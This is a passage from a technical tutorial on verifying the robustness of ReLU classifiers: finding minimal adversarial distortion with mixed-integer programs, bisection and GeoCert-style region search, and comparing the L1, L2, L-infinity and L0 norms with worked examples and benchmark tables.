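If b is active, its output equals its input, which is 2t − 1 at the corner. B's logit is then at most (2t + 2) + 2(2t − 1) = 6t, so t must be at least 2/3. Since p is still 5/6 in the relaxation, the solver splits on a. B's logit is at most 2 if a is inactive and at most 7t − 1 if a is active. The second bound reaches 4 at t = 5/7. Both p and q are now whole numbers, so (5/7, 5/7) is an adversarial example, and no remaining case could contain a closer one.

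The search solved five linear programs and found the distance exactly, whereas five bisection queries left a bracket 0.031 wide. Splitting on *a* first would also have taken five programs, but the lower bound after the first split would have been 1/2 instead of 2/3. In a large search, weaker early bounds mean the solver discards fewer cases and has to split more.

### The best solution found and the proved lower bound

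Throughout the search, the solver tracks the incumbent, which is the distance to the closest adversarial example found so far, and a lower bound, which is the smallest relaxation value among the cases still open. It discards any case whose relaxation value is at least as large as the incumbent, because that case cannot contain a closer adversarial example. The true distance always lies between the lower bound and the incumbent, so a user who stops the search early still knows a range that contains it.

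Tjeng and colleagues released their verifier as MIPVerify, a package for the Julia programming language. One of its tutorials searches for the image nearest to a picture of a 7 that a small network labels as a 9. The program has 60 variables restricted to 0 or 1. An older version of the commercial solver Gurobi recorded this progress:

| Time | Cases explored | Closest example so far | Proved lower bound |
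|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0 | 0.497 | 0 |
| 10 s | 254 | 0.205 | 0 |
| 21 s | 764 | 0.096 | 0 |
| 27 s | 893 | 0.057 | 0.004 |
| 34 s | 1,255 | 0.046 | 0.025 |
| 40 s | 1,734 | 0.046 | 0.032 |
| 43 s | 2,020 | 0.046 | 0.046 |

For more than half of the run, the lower bound was zero, so the solver had proved nothing about safety. It found the nearest example after 34 seconds and spent the remaining nine seconds proving that no closer one exists. With a time limit of 10 seconds, the same search returned a lower bound of zero and an example more than four times as far away as the nearest one. Stopping early always gives valid bounds, but they may be too loose to be useful.

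The MIPVerify tutorial also shows other stopping rules, two of which turn the minimization into a decision query. To check only whether radius 0.02 is safe, a user can stop the solver once the lower bound passes 0.02, which took 29 seconds here and amounts to an UNSAT answer. The solver can also stop at the first adversarial example it finds within 0.2, which took 12 seconds and amounts to SAT.

A third rule stops the search when the gap between the two numbers falls below a chosen share of the incumbent. With that share set to 40 percent, the search ended after 32 seconds with the bracket 0.029 to 0.046. Gurobi labelled this result "optimal" because it met the requested gap, so anyone who collects distances from many runs should save both numbers rather than rely on the status alone. MIPVerify's *Batch Processing* describes an option that reruns only the inputs for which an earlier run found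 an adversarial example but did not prove it the closest.

### One program per label, or one for all

To get the untargeted distance, a user can solve one program for each wrong label and take the minimum. Once one label has an adversarial example at distance d, the programs for the remaining labels can include the constraint t ≤ d. The solver then discards every case whose relaxation value exceeds d, and it soon proves the program infeasible if the label has no example within that distance. The bisection method checks for a closer example with a single query at just under the best distance. The mixed-integer program makes this check and, if there is a closer example, finds the closest one in the same run.

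A single program can also cover all the wrong labels. It needs a variable w equal to the largest wrong logit, and the condition w ≥ zₛ. Tjeng and colleagues encode a maximum with one 0/1 variable cₖ per label. If Lₖ is a lower bound on zₖ, and Uₖ′ is the largest upper bound among the other wrong logits, the constraints are:

- w ≥ zₖ for every wrong label k
- w ≤ zₖ + (1 − cₖ)(Uₖ′ − Lₖ) for every wrong label k
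- the cₖ add up to 1

For the one label with cₖ = 1, the first two constraints force w = zₖ. For every other label, the right-hand side of the second constraint is at least Uₖ′, which is no smaller than the largest wrong logit, so the constraint has no effect. A label whose upper bound is below some other label's lower bound can never have the largest logit, so it needs no variable.

The MIPVerify tutorial ran both versions on its picture of a 7, searching within an L-infinity distance of 0.15.

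| Wrong labels allowed | Distance found | Solve time |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.104 | 532 s |
| 9 | 0.046 | 45 s |
| 8 or 9 | 0.046 | 24 s |
| Any of the nine | 0.046 | 102 s |

Separate runs for 8 and 9 took 577 seconds, nearly all of it spent on finding the exact distance for 8. The combined run only had to show that no input classified as 8 is closer than 0.046. These are single runs on one image, and luck clearly plays a part, since the combined run was faster than the run for 9 alone. The tutorial's general advice is only that solving for several labels together usually takes no longer than solving for them one after another. A combined run also gives only the smallest distance, so finding a nearest example for every wrong digit still requires nine programs.

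### Bounds need a region, but the radius is unknown

A decision query has a fixed radius, and the bounds on each unit follow from it. A program that minimizes the distance still needs constant bounds l and u before the search starts, and they must hold everywhere the nearest adversarial example might be. If the region used to compute them is too small, it may exclude that example, but too large a region loosens the bounds, which makes the triangles taller and the relaxation weaker.

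In the two-ReLU network, the relaxation weakens quickly as the box grows. Repeating the root calculation for a box of radius R gives a lower bound of 8R/(7R − 1) − R for R between 5/7 and 9/7, and zero for any larger box.

| Radius of the box | Lower bound from the root relaxation |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.333 |
| 0.8 | 0.591 |
| 0.75 | 0.662 |
| 5/7 (0.714) | 0.714 |

Once R reaches 9/7, the triangles are so tall that the relaxation can give B a logit of 4 at the starting point. The root relaxation in the search for a 9 also had a value of zero, probably for the same reason. In this example, no splitting is needed when the box's radius equals the true distance.

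The box usually comes from an attack, as with the point (1, 1) in the example. A closer adversarial example gives tighter bounds, so a good attack helps more here than in bisection, where halving the starting distance saves only one query.

If the attack fails or finds only a distant example, the search can start with a small box and enlarge it each time the program is infeasible, since infeasibility means the minimal distance exceeds the box's radius. The first feasible box gives the exact answer, because every point outside it is farther from x₀ than the closest adversarial example inside.

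MIPVerify leaves this choice to the user. According to MIPVerify's *Single Image*, the part of the manual that documents the search, the region is unrestricted unless the user sets one. The tutorial shows what this default can cost. For the image that the network labels as a 9, at a distance of 0.046, it gives these times:

| Search region | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 41 to 47 s in repeated runs | 0.046 |
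| Box of radius 0.15 | 45 s | 0.046 |
| Box of radius 0.05 | 14 s | 0.046 |
| Box of radius 0.03 | 0.6 s | infeasible |

A box more than three times as wide as the minimal distortion did not reduce the solve time, but one just wider than it cut the time by about two thirds. Trying a radius of 0.03 and then 0.05 would have taken about 15 seconds in total. This is a favourable case, because a user who does not know the minimal distortion is unlikely to choose 0.05 as the second radius.

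### Computing the bounds

Interval arithmetic is one of several ways to bound a unit's input over a given region. It works layer by layer. To get the upper bound, it multiplies each positive weight by the largest value of the corresponding unit in the previous layer and each negative weight by the smallest, then adds the results. This is fast, and it is exact for the first hidden layer because the inputs in a box vary independently, but it ignores the dependencies among deeper units.

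Suppose the two-ReLU network had another layer containing a unit c with the input a − 2b. In the box of radius 1, three methods give three ranges for that input:

| Method | Lowest input | Highest input |
|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | −2 | 4 |
| Linear program | −1 | 3.33 |
| Mixed-integer program | 0 | 3 |

To bound a − 2b from below, interval arithmetic combines a's smallest output, 0, with b's largest, 1, though b reaches 1 only at (1, 1), where a is 4. A linear program minimizes or maximizes a − 2b with a and b tied to the same two inputs, but still replaces each ReLU with its triangle relaxation. A mixed-integer program keeps the ReLUs exact. Only the mixed-integer program shows that c's input is never negative, so c needs no 0/1 variable, but computing such a bound can take exponentially long.

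Tjeng and colleagues therefore start with interval arithmetic and use linear programs only for units whose phase is still undecided, because a sharper bound would not improve the encoding of a unit already known to be always active or always inactive. They call this procedure progressive bounds tightening. They also correct a claim by Cheng and colleagues about using mixed-integer programs to compute these bounds. Stopping such a program early still gives a valid bound, because the solver has a proved bound on the unit's input at every point in its run.

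By default, MIPVerify computes bounds with mixed-integer programs, each limited to 20 seconds when Gurobi is the solver. In the tutorial's unrestricted search, the whole run took 52 seconds with interval arithmetic, 44 with linear programs and 360 with mixed-integer programs. About 300 of those 360 seconds were spent computing bounds, and the main search that followed was no faster than with the other two methods.

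### How much each improvement contributes

Tjeng and colleagues measured the effects of their improvements by removing them one at a time. They used a convolutional digit classifier with 4,804 ReLUs, trained to resist attacks. For each input, they checked whether an adversarial example existed within an L-infinity distance of 0.1, rather than finding the minimal distance. Build time is the time spent computing bounds, and solve time is the time spent on the search.

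| Removed | Mean build time | Mean solve time | Mean cases explored | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.44 s | 0.08 s | 1.91 | 0% |
| Progressive tightening | 7.66 s | 0.11 s | 1.91 | 0% |
| Restricted region | 1.49 s | 56.47 s | 649.63 | 0.47% |
| Separate l and u | 4,465 s | 133.03 s | 1,279.06 | 3% |

The third row matters most for computing a distance. Without the restricted region, the program computed its bounds over all valid images and added the limit of 0.1 only afterwards. The answers were the same, but the mean solve time rose about 700-fold and the number of cases about 340-fold. Minimizing the distance with no box involves the same wide bounds and no limit on the radius, so it should be at least as hard.

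One advantage of wide bounds is that the program has to compute them only once, because they hold for all valid images. This took 3,593 seconds, which the table leaves out, or about a third of a second per image over 10,000 images. However, wide bounds also slow the searches, which adds far more time than reusing the bounds saves.

The last row shows the effect of a simplification used by Cheng and colleagues, Lomuscio and Maganti, and Dutta and colleagues. They replaced −l and u with a single constant M, the larger of the two. In the running example, M is 4 for a and 3 for b. The relaxation can then give B a logit of 4.5 at the starting point, and the root bound drops from 1/3 to 0. In the experiment, most of the added time went into computing the bounds. The linear programs for deeper layers contain the constraints of earlier layers, so a weak encoding weakens those programs too.

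Fischetti and Jo used separate constants, but not the restricted region. Tjeng and colleagues expected their verifier to be at least ten times faster. They could not test this directly because none of the four earlier programs had public code, so they based the comparison on the ablation.

### Tighter encodings

The triangle is the tightest relaxation possible for someone who knows only the range of a unit's total input. The individual inputs have ranges of their own, which can rule out more. At the point (1, −1) in the running example, b's total input is −1 and its output is 0, but the triangle allows an output as high as 0.5. Two further constraints exclude this:

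- b ≤ x₁ + 1 − q
- b ≤ x₂ + 1 − q

Both constraints hold in either phase. If b is active, its output x₁ + x₂ − 1 cannot exceed x₁ or x₂, because neither input exceeds 1. If b is inactive, the constraints only require each input to be at least −1. At (1, −1), the second constraint becomes b ≤ −q, which forces b to be 0.

A full set of such constraints gives the convex hull of the unit, the tightest relaxation of a single ReLU. Describing the hull for a unit with n inputs takes either about 2ⁿ constraints or n additional variables. In a network that classifies digits from 784 pixels, the second option would add 784 variables for every first-layer unit, so each linear program would take longer to solve.

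*Partition-Based Formulations for Mixed-Integer Optimization of Trained ReLU Neural Networks* (Tsay, Thebelt and colleagues, 2021) presents a compromise between the big-M and convex-hull formulations. It divides a unit's inputs into a few groups and adds one variable for each group's share of the weighted sum. Using a single group is equivalent to big-M, and using one group per input gives the convex hull. Splitting a group in two always tightens the relaxation. The paper recommends sorting the inputs by weight and cutting the list into equal parts, so that each group contains similar weights. Random groups did worse, and with tightened bounds, plain big-M outperformed badly chosen groups.

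The experiments tested the method by minimizing the L1 distance for digit classifiers with two hidden layers. The target label was the network's second choice, and each problem had a one-hour time limit. Average solve times include only the problems that were solved under all three encodings.

| Units per layer | Big-M: solved, average time | Two groups | Four groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 52, 675 s | 93, 151 s | 89, 167 s |
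| 75 | 16, 547 s | 37, 311 s | 31, 424 s |
| 100 | 7, 711 s | 13, 573 s | 10, 778 s |

Using two groups worked best throughout. Using four groups also solved more problems than big-M, but took longer on average on the largest network. The gain is substantial at 50 units per layer, but at 100 even the best encoding solved only 13 problems.

Tsay and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the unbounded search region. In another experiment, they limited the L1 distance to 2.5 and searched for the point with the largest advantage for a wrong label. On a digit classifier with the same layer sizes, big-M solved 92 of 100 of these problems in an hour, compared with 7 minimizations. The comparison is inexact because the bounded task used random wrong labels, but the average minimal distance on that network was only 2.73, so the two tasks covered similar distances.

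The tighter encoding would not speed up the running example. The root relaxation reaches its minimum on the diagonal, where the additional constraints allow the same outputs as the triangles, so the lower bound remains 1/3.

The plain big-M encoding is often good enough for small networks. Zhao, Tsay and Kronqvist (2023), in *Model-based feature selection for neural networks*, used it because solving time did not limit their work. They tested whether a digit classifier that reads fewer pixels is harder to attack. With two hidden layers of 20 units, the average L-infinity distance to a randomly chosen wrong label was 0.101 for a network reading all 784 pixels, 0.140 for one reading 100 and 0.161 for one reading 50. An attacker has fewer pixels to change, but accuracy also fell, from 95.7 percent with all pixels to at most 86.6 percent with 50.

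Big-M is still in use. In 2026, Troxell and colleagues used it to compute exact distances for networks with 50 inputs, five labels and two hidden layers of up to 100 units each. They bounded the units with interval arithmetic alone.

### Choosing between minimization and bisection

Both methods have to rule out every point closer than the nearest adversarial example. Bisection does this with an UNSAT query at a radius just below the true distance, using bounds computed for that radius. Minimization searches a box whose radius is set by the best example known at the start. If an attack has found an example close to the minimum, the two regions are nearly the same size, and minimization needs only one search where bisection needs several. If the best known example is many times farther away than the nearest one, minimization has much weaker bounds throughout, and bisection can easily be faster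 despite its repeated searches because it searches smaller regions.

The choice between bisection and direct minimization may depend on the available software. Bisection works with any complete verifier, including the specialized programs that compete each year on yes-or-no queries, so it can use better verifiers as they appear. Minimization needs a program that can optimize a distance, which in practice usually means a general MILP solver. Tjeng and colleagues' program was hundreds of times faster than Reluplex at finding minimal distances on small networks, but newer verifiers have since replaced Reluplex.

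Bisection needs another query each time the tolerance is halved, and queries are hardest near the true distance. Minimization finds the exact minimum, up to the solver's numerical tolerance, without repeated queries. It is the better choice for small networks when the exact value matters, or when a single program can cover all the wrong labels. If the only question is whether a particular radius is safe, one decision query is enough.

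The two methods also combine well. Queries at small radii can be fast (the refutation at 0.03 took 0.6 seconds), so a few of them add little time, and any SAT answer shrinks the box for the minimization. Once the upper end of the search interval is only slightly above the lower end, a single minimization in a box whose radius is the upper end can replace the remaining queries.

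## Choosing the norm: L1, L2 and L-infinity

A norm determines which changes count as small. Suppose an attacker changes every pixel of a 28-by-28 picture by 0.1, on a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white. The picture has 784 pixels, so the change has size 0.1 in L-infinity, 2.8 in L2 and 78.4 in L1. Turning one black pixel white has size 1 in all three norms. The faint change to the whole picture is therefore a tenth the size of the single-pixel change in L-infinity, but about 78 times its size in L1.

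The choice of norm can reverse which of two classifiers is more robust. At the input (0, 0), a classifier with the margin 1 − x₁ is at distance 1 from a tie in every norm. A classifier with the margin 1 − 0.7x₁ − 0.7x₂ is at distance 0.71 in L-infinity and 1.43 in L1, so it is less robust than the first in L-infinity but more robust in L1. Carlini and colleagues call the choice of metric a difficult question and use L1 and L-infinity for consistency with earlier work. Tjeng and colleagues also leave open how to define the changes that keep an image looking the same to a person.

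### What the nearest adversarial examples look like

In the running example, the nearest adversarial points lie where both units are active, on the line 4x₁ + 3x₂ = 5. The distance from x₀ to the points with w·x = c is

|c − w·x₀| / ‖w‖\*,

where ‖w‖\* is the dual norm, the largest value that w·δ can reach when δ has size 1. In L-infinity, every coordinate can move by 1, so the dual norm is the sum of the absolute weights. In L1, the best use of the budget is to spend all of it on the coordinate with the largest weight, so the dual norm is that weight. L2 is its own dual, and the best direction is that of w itself.

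| Norm | Dual norm of (4, 3) | Distance | Nearest point |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 4 + 3 = 7 | 5/7 | (5/7, 5/7) |
| L2 | √(16 + 9) = 5 | 1 | (0.8, 0.6) |
| L1 | 4 | 1.25 | (1.25, 0) |

All three points lie in the region where both units are active, so the formula applies. The other regions contain nothing closer. Their closest point, (2, −1), is at distance 2.236 in L2 and 3 in L1.

Images show the same pattern. The nearest adversarial example in L-infinity tends to change many pixels by the same small amount, which looks like faint noise. In L2, the change is larger where the network is more sensitive. In L1, the change is confined to a few pixels. A pixel cannot go beyond black or white, so once the most influential pixel reaches its limit, any further change is made to the next most influential one.

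### What a distance in one norm implies about another

For any change δ with n coordinates,

‖δ‖∞ ≤ ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ‖δ‖₁.

The first inequality holds because the square of the largest coordinate is one of the terms in the sum of squares. The second holds because squaring the L1 norm gives the same sum of squares plus some products of absolute values, none of them negative. In the other direction,

‖δ‖₂ ≤ √n ‖δ‖∞,  ‖δ‖₁ ≤ √n ‖δ‖₂  and  ‖δ‖₁ ≤ n ‖δ‖∞.

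Each of the n squared entries of δ is at most ‖δ‖∞², so ‖δ‖₂ ≤ √n ‖δ‖∞. The average of the squared entries is at least the square of the average absolute entry, so ‖δ‖₂²/n ≥ (‖δ‖₁/n)², which gives ‖δ‖₁ ≤ √n ‖δ‖₂. Combining the two gives ‖δ‖₁ ≤ n ‖δ‖∞.

The minimal distortions in the three norms, d∞, d₂ and d₁, obey the same inequalities. The adversarial point nearest in L2 has an L-infinity distance of at most d₂, so d∞ ≤ d₂. The point nearest in L-infinity has an L2 distance of at most √n d∞, so d₂ ≤ √n d∞. The same argument works for the other pairs.

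With two inputs, these limits are close together. In the example, d∞ is 5/7, so d₂ must lie between 0.714 and 1.010, and its true value is 1. With n = 784 pixels, √n is 28, so an L-infinity distance of 0.1 allows an L2 distance from 0.1 to 2.8 and an L1 distance from 0.1 to 78.4. No better general limits exist, because a classifier that depends on only one pixel attains the lower ends and one that weighs all pixels equally attains the upper ends.

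Trained networks fall in between. For two small digit classifiers, Jordan and colleagues computed average distances of 0.191 and 0.187 in L-infinity and 1.555 and 1.607 in L2, about eight times as large. Someone who knew only the first network's L-infinity average could place its L2 average only between 0.19 and 5.35. Anyone who needs a distance in a particular norm should therefore compute it in that norm.

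### Encoding L-infinity and L1

The L-infinity ball is a box, so it is the easiest of the three to encode. A decision query needs only a lower and an upper bound on each input, and a minimization needs one extra variable, t.

The L1 ball requires the absolute values of the changes to add up to at most r. Reluplex, as first released, had no absolute value, but Carlini and colleagues built one from a ReLU:

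|x| = max(x, −x) = ReLU(2x) − x.

For x = 3 this gives 6 − 3 = 3, and for x = −3 it gives 0 + 3 = 3. This encoding extended Reluplex to L1, although Jordan and colleagues later wrote that SMT solvers handle only L-infinity.

Encoding the L1 norm adds one ReLU per pixel, or 784 for an MNIST digit, to a network with only 72 hidden units. Some of the new ReLUs are easy to handle because a pixel that is already black can only get lighter, which fixes the phase of its ReLU. The L1 searches still took longer, and on the ordinary network only 6 of 90 finished, compared with 38 in L-infinity. Carlini and colleagues attribute this to the added ReLUs and to much larger starting distances, which require more bisection steps. The extra steps probably matter less, since a typical search on the adversarially trained network needs only 13 queries in L1, compared with 8 in L-infinity.

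A mixed-integer program needs no additional ReLUs or 0/1 variables. Tjeng and colleagues give each input a continuous helper variable sᵢ and minimize the sum of the helpers:

```
minimize    s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ
subject to  sᵢ ≥ xᵢ − x₀ᵢ      for every input coordinate i
            sᵢ ≥ x₀ᵢ − xᵢ      for every input coordinate i
            the constraints for the network, the label and valid inputs
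```

The two inequalities only require sᵢ to be at least |xᵢ − x₀ᵢ|, but at the minimum the two are equal. The helpers appear in no other constraint, so if one exceeded the absolute value, the solver could reduce the objective by lowering it, without changing any other variable. The trick would fail in a program that maximized the distance, because the helpers could then grow without limit.

The same helpers also work in a decision query, with the added constraint that they sum to at most r. They need not equal the absolute values there. Each helper is at least as large as the absolute value it stands for, so if the helpers sum to at most r, the absolute values do too. Reluplex accepts these constraints because they are all linear, so the 784 additional ReLUs were avoidable.

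Minimal L1 distortion has since become a test problem for research on integer programming. Tsay and colleagues used it to compare encodings of a ReLU. *FormuEvo* (2026) uses a language model to search for formulations that solvers can handle faster, and includes minimal L1 distortion among its problems.

### L2: a curved ball

For the L2 norm, the program minimizes the squared distance (x₁ − x₀₁)² + … + (xₙ − x₀ₙ)², and the square root of the result is the L2 distance. This objective needs no helper variables. It is quadratic and the constraints stay linear, so the problem is a mixed-integer quadratic program (MIQP). Branch and bound works as before, except that each relaxation is a convex quadratic program instead of a linear one.

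A decision query constrains the same sum of squares to be at most r². Tjeng and colleagues note that a query is a MILP only if the region it searches is a union of polyhedra, which have flat sides. An L2 ball is round, so the solver must support quadratic constraints, which is more demanding than supporting a quadratic objective.

The commercial solvers Gurobi and CPLEX accept both forms together with 0/1 variables. The open-source solvers GLPK and Cbc solve only linear mixed-integer programs, so they can compute L1 and L-infinity distances but not L2. Reluplex also works only with linear constraints and ReLUs.

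A linear solver can still prove a lower bound on the L2 distance. The L2 ball of radius r fits inside both the L-infinity box of radius r and the L1 ball of radius √n r, so if their overlap contains no adversarial example, neither does the L2 ball. In the running example, the overlap is an octagon, and it contains no adversarial point until r reaches about 0.954. The box alone would give a lower bound of only 0.714, and the true distance is 1. With 784 pixels, the corners of the box are 28r from the center in L2, while no point of the overlap is farther than 5.3r, because ‖δ‖₂² is at most ‖δ‖∞ times ‖δ‖₁. If the solver returns SAT, it has found a real adversarial example, but the example's L2 distance may be greater than r.

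### Bounds on the units in L1 and L2

The bounds on the units in a mixed-integer program are usually computed from a box around x₀. An L1 or L2 ball of radius r fits in the box of radius r, so bounds from that box are valid. However, they are often useless, because a box of radius 1 already contains every valid image and minimal distances in these norms can exceed 1. The average minimal distance was 2.73 in L1 for one of Tsay and colleagues' networks and about 1.6 in L2 for the two networks of Jordan and colleagues.

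Bounds that use the ball itself are much tighter. As x moves through a ball of radius r, the input to a first-layer unit with weights w changes by at most r‖w‖\*. For a unit with 784 weights of equal size ω, that is 784ωr in L-infinity, 28ωr in L2 and only ωr in L1. In the running example, the radii at which the two units become unstable are:

| Unit | L-infinity | L2 | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.333 | 0.447 | 0.5 |
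| b | 0.5 | 0.707 | 1 |

For deeper units, a linear program can include the L1 constraint and its helpers directly when it computes the bounds.

### Searching one linear region at a time

Another family of methods searches the network's linear regions one at a time, without 0/1 variables. The nearest adversarial point in a single region is easy to find in any of the three norms, so the difficulty is choosing which regions to search.

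The earliest version, *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints* (Bastani, Ioannou and colleagues, 2016), uses linear constraints to minimize the L-infinity distance within the region that contains x₀. The result is a real adversarial example, but a nearer one may lie outside that region. In the running example, only unit *a* is active in the starting region, and the nearest adversarial point there is (2, −1), at L-infinity distance 2. The minimum across all regions is 5/7.

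*Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein, 2018) added a test for whether the nearest adversarial point in the input's linear region is also the nearest overall. It is if it lies closer to the input than the region's nearest border. Otherwise the method crosses that border, searches the region on the other side and repeats the test with the next border. It checks at most five neighbouring regions, so it often gave only lower and upper bounds on the minimal distortion.

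GeoCert, the algorithm of Jordan and colleagues, continues until the answer is exact. It keeps a list of facets, the flat pieces that bound the regions, sorted by their distance from x₀. Most facets mark where a ReLU switches phase. The others lie on the decision boundary, where a wrong label ties with the original one. The algorithm runs as follows:

1. Find the region that contains x₀, compute the distance to each of its facets and put them on the list.
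2. Take the nearest facet off the list.
3. If it lies on the decision boundary, stop. Its distance is the minimal distortion.
4. Otherwise, cross it. If the region on the other side is new, add that region's facets to the list. Return to step 2.

Computing the distance to a facet takes a linear program in L1 and L-infinity and a quadratic program in L2. Here is the run on the example in L2:

| Facet taken | Distance | Region entered | Facets added, with distances |
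|---|---|---|---|
| None (start) | 0 | Only a active | a switches off, 0.447; b switches on, 0.707; decision boundary, 2.236 |
| a switches off | 0.447 | Neither active | b switches on, 3.606 |
| b switches on | 0.707 | Both active | Decision boundary, 1; a switches off, 3.606 |
| Decision boundary | 1 | None (stop) | None |

The nearest adversarial point is (0.8, 0.6), and GeoCert never enters the region where only b is active. The distances 0.447 and 0.707 are also the L2 radii at which a and b become unstable.

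The method is correct because the distances it takes off the list never decrease. A straight line from x₀ to any unexplored point must first cross some facet on the list, so every unexplored point is at least as far away as the nearest listed facet. When that facet lies on the decision boundary, GeoCert has ruled out any closer adversarial example. For the same reason, each distance taken off the list is a proved lower bound on the minimal distortion, even if the run is stopped early.

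The argument also depends on the regions meeting face to face, as those of a ReLU network do, so that each facet has at most one region on each side. For k arbitrary overlapping shapes in n dimensions, the outer boundary can have about kⁿ⁻¹ flat pieces, too many to list. When the shapes meet face to face, the boundary has at most as many pieces as there are inequalities defining the shapes.

### Making GeoCert faster

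A region can have as many facets as the network has ReLUs, and solving an optimization problem for each would be slow. Once any adversarial example is known, GeoCert can ignore facets that lie farther from the input than that example. Checking whether a facet's plane misses the remaining search box takes only simple arithmetic, and a ReLU that is stable within the box has no facet there.

To get such an example quickly, Jordan and colleagues run a gradient attack from several random starting points, then bisect along the line from each result back to x₀. Each bisection step only requires evaluating the network. In the running example, this would move the attack's point from (1, 1) to (5/7, 5/7), whose L2 distance of 1.010 is within about 1 percent of the minimum.

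A second improvement changes the order of the list. Instead of sorting facets by distance alone, GeoCert can sort them by the smallest value on each facet of

distance from x₀ + margin / Lipschitz constant.

The second term is a lower bound on the remaining distance to the decision boundary. The margin is zero on that boundary, so the value there is the plain distance and the final answer does not change. In the example, the margin falls by at most 5 per unit of L2 distance. On the facet where a switches off, the margin is 4, so its value rises from 0.447 to 0.447 + 4/5 = 1.247. The facet where b switches on has the value 1, so GeoCert crosses it first, finds the decision boundary at 1 and stops without entering the region where neither unit is active.

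When there are several wrong labels, computing this value requires a separate program for each one, but it can greatly reduce the number of regions explored. On the full ten-digit task, the average fell from 17.1 to 9.7 for a network with 70 hidden units, and from 90.3 to 27.5 for one with 40.

### How GeoCert compares with other methods

Jordan and colleagues tested GeoCert on 128 images and two networks that distinguish the digits 1 and 7. They compared it with a mixed-integer program and with Fast-Lip, a quick Lipschitz method that gives only a lower bound.

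| Hidden units | Norm | Exact distance | Fast-Lip bound | GeoCert time | Mixed-integer time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | L-infinity | 0.191 | 0.136 | 1.3 s | 0.9 s |
| 40 | L-infinity | 0.187 | 0.132 | 4.0 s | 0.7 s |
| 70 | L2 | 1.555 | 1.289 | 4.8 s | 4.0 s |
| 40 | L2 | 1.607 | 1.319 | 21.9 s | 5.8 s |

GeoCert and the mixed-integer program gave the same averages, and the mixed-integer program was faster each time. It took four to eight times as long in L2 as in L-infinity. GeoCert took longer on the 40-unit network than on the 70-unit network, which has fewer regions near the inputs and only ten units in its first layer. GeoCert explored about 26 regions per image on the 40-unit network and about 5 on the 70-unit network.

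GeoCert did better when neither method could finish. On a network with three hidden layers of 20 units and a limit of five minutes per image, its L2 lower bounds for five images ranged from 1.36 to 2.50. The mixed-integer program proved bounds of 1 or 2 for the same images, lower than GeoCert's in every case. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the mixed-integer program, though, because it tested only the radii 0.5, 1, 2, 4 and so on, and could not report a bound between them.

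Whether this approach can work on a larger network depends on the number of regions. Forty ReLUs allow about a trillion phase combinations, and GeoCert needed fewer than a hundred regions on average. But Jordan and colleagues trained these networks with a penalty on weight size, which pushes many weights toward zero and probably leaves fewer regions. *Bounding The Number of Linear Regions in Local Area for Neural Networks* (2020) found that training tends to move region borders away from the training points, and that balls centered on training points tend to contain more regions than balls centered elsewhere. Small radii around ordinary images may therefore take little computation to search, while larger ones quickly take much more.

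*Fast Geometric Projections for Local Robustness Certification* (2020) speeds up the work within each region. It checks L2 robustness by projecting the input onto planes instead of using a constraint solver, and it runs many of these projections in parallel. A projection takes one application of the dual-norm formula, whereas the exact distance to a facet takes a quadratic program. The method was several orders of magnitude faster than earlier exact tools and worked on deeper networks. However, a plane extends beyond its facet, so it can be closer to the input than the facet is. In the starting region of the example, the plane of the decision boundary is 1.342 from x₀, but the part of it inside the region is 2.236 away. A method that relies on planes alone can therefore enter regions unnecessarily or leave some queries undecided.

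### L0: counting the changed pixels

L0 is the number of pixels that change by any amount. It is not strictly a norm, since doubling a change leaves its L0 size the same, but it describes an attacker who can alter a few pixels completely. In the running example, the L0 distance is 1, because (1.25, 0) changes only one input. If both inputs had to stay between 0 and 1, changing only one would not be enough to reach the boundary, and the distance would be 2.

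The L0 ball is a union of many boxes, one for each set of pixels that may change. A 784-pixel image of a digit has about 2.4 trillion sets of five pixels. A mixed-integer program can represent the choice with a 0/1 variable cᵢ and the constraint |xᵢ − x₀ᵢ| ≤ cᵢ for each pixel, and minimize the sum of the cᵢ. The other norms don't need these 784 extra variables. If the solver relaxes them to fractions, each cᵢ shrinks to the size of its pixel's change and the objective becomes the L1 distance.

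No pixel can change by more than 1, so the L0 distance is at least the L1 distance, rounded up. In the example with inputs between 0 and 1, the L1 distance is 4/3, at (1, 1/3), so both inputs must change. An L1 distance above 5 would rule out every attack on five pixels.

*FocusBranch* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) presents a verifier built for L0. It decides whether an attack exists within a fixed pixel budget, set between 3 and 6 in the experiments, rather than finding the minimum number of pixels. It starts from a linear lower bound on the margin. The minimum of a linear function is easy to compute even over an L0 ball. For each pixel, the verifier finds the largest drop in the bound that the pixel can cause within its range, then adds up the largest of these drops, as many as the budget allows. If the bound stays positive after that total drop, the image is safe within the budget.

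For larger budgets this bound is too loose, so FocusBranch splits the problem into cases. Each case names a set of pixels and requires that at least a certain number of the changed pixels come from it. The bound gets tighter because the sum can no longer take all its pixels from wherever the drops are largest. FocusBranch has two ways to split a case further:

- **Fixing another pixel.** The verifier makes one case for each pixel that could join those already fixed. If it proves safety with a budget of five and one pixel fixed, it has covered about 15.5 billion sets of five at once.
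- **Shrinking the set.** The verifier replaces a set with smaller, overlapping ones that together contain every combination it must check. For example, the sets {1, 2, 3}, {1, 2, 4} and {2, 3, 4} together contain all six pairs that can be formed from the pixels 1, 2, 3 and 4.

FocusBranch samples cases at the start to estimate which kind of splitting will be faster. If it has fixed as many pixels as the budget allows and the bound still fails, it solves a mixed-integer program for those pixels alone. Only 7.4 percent of the verified images needed this step.

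The tests covered 13 image classifiers, with a limit of 30 minutes per image for all but the largest network. The tests excluded images for which an attack within the budget was already known.

| Pixel budget | Images tested | Proved safe | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 954 | 952 | 99.8% |
| 4 | 849 | 839 | 98.8% |
| 5 | 740 | 641 | 86.6% |
| 6 | 646 | 367 | 56.8% |

At a budget of five, the best earlier verifier proved 375 of the 740 images safe. Part of FocusBranch's gain comes from processing many cases at once on a GPU. With all parallel processing turned off, FocusBranch proved 292 images safe on fully connected networks, compared with 197 for the earlier verifier, but 140 on convolutional networks, compared with 155. A plain mixed-integer program for the whole problem proved 1,245 images safe on the fully connected networks, where FocusBranch proved 1,599. The program proved none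 safe on the convolutional networks.

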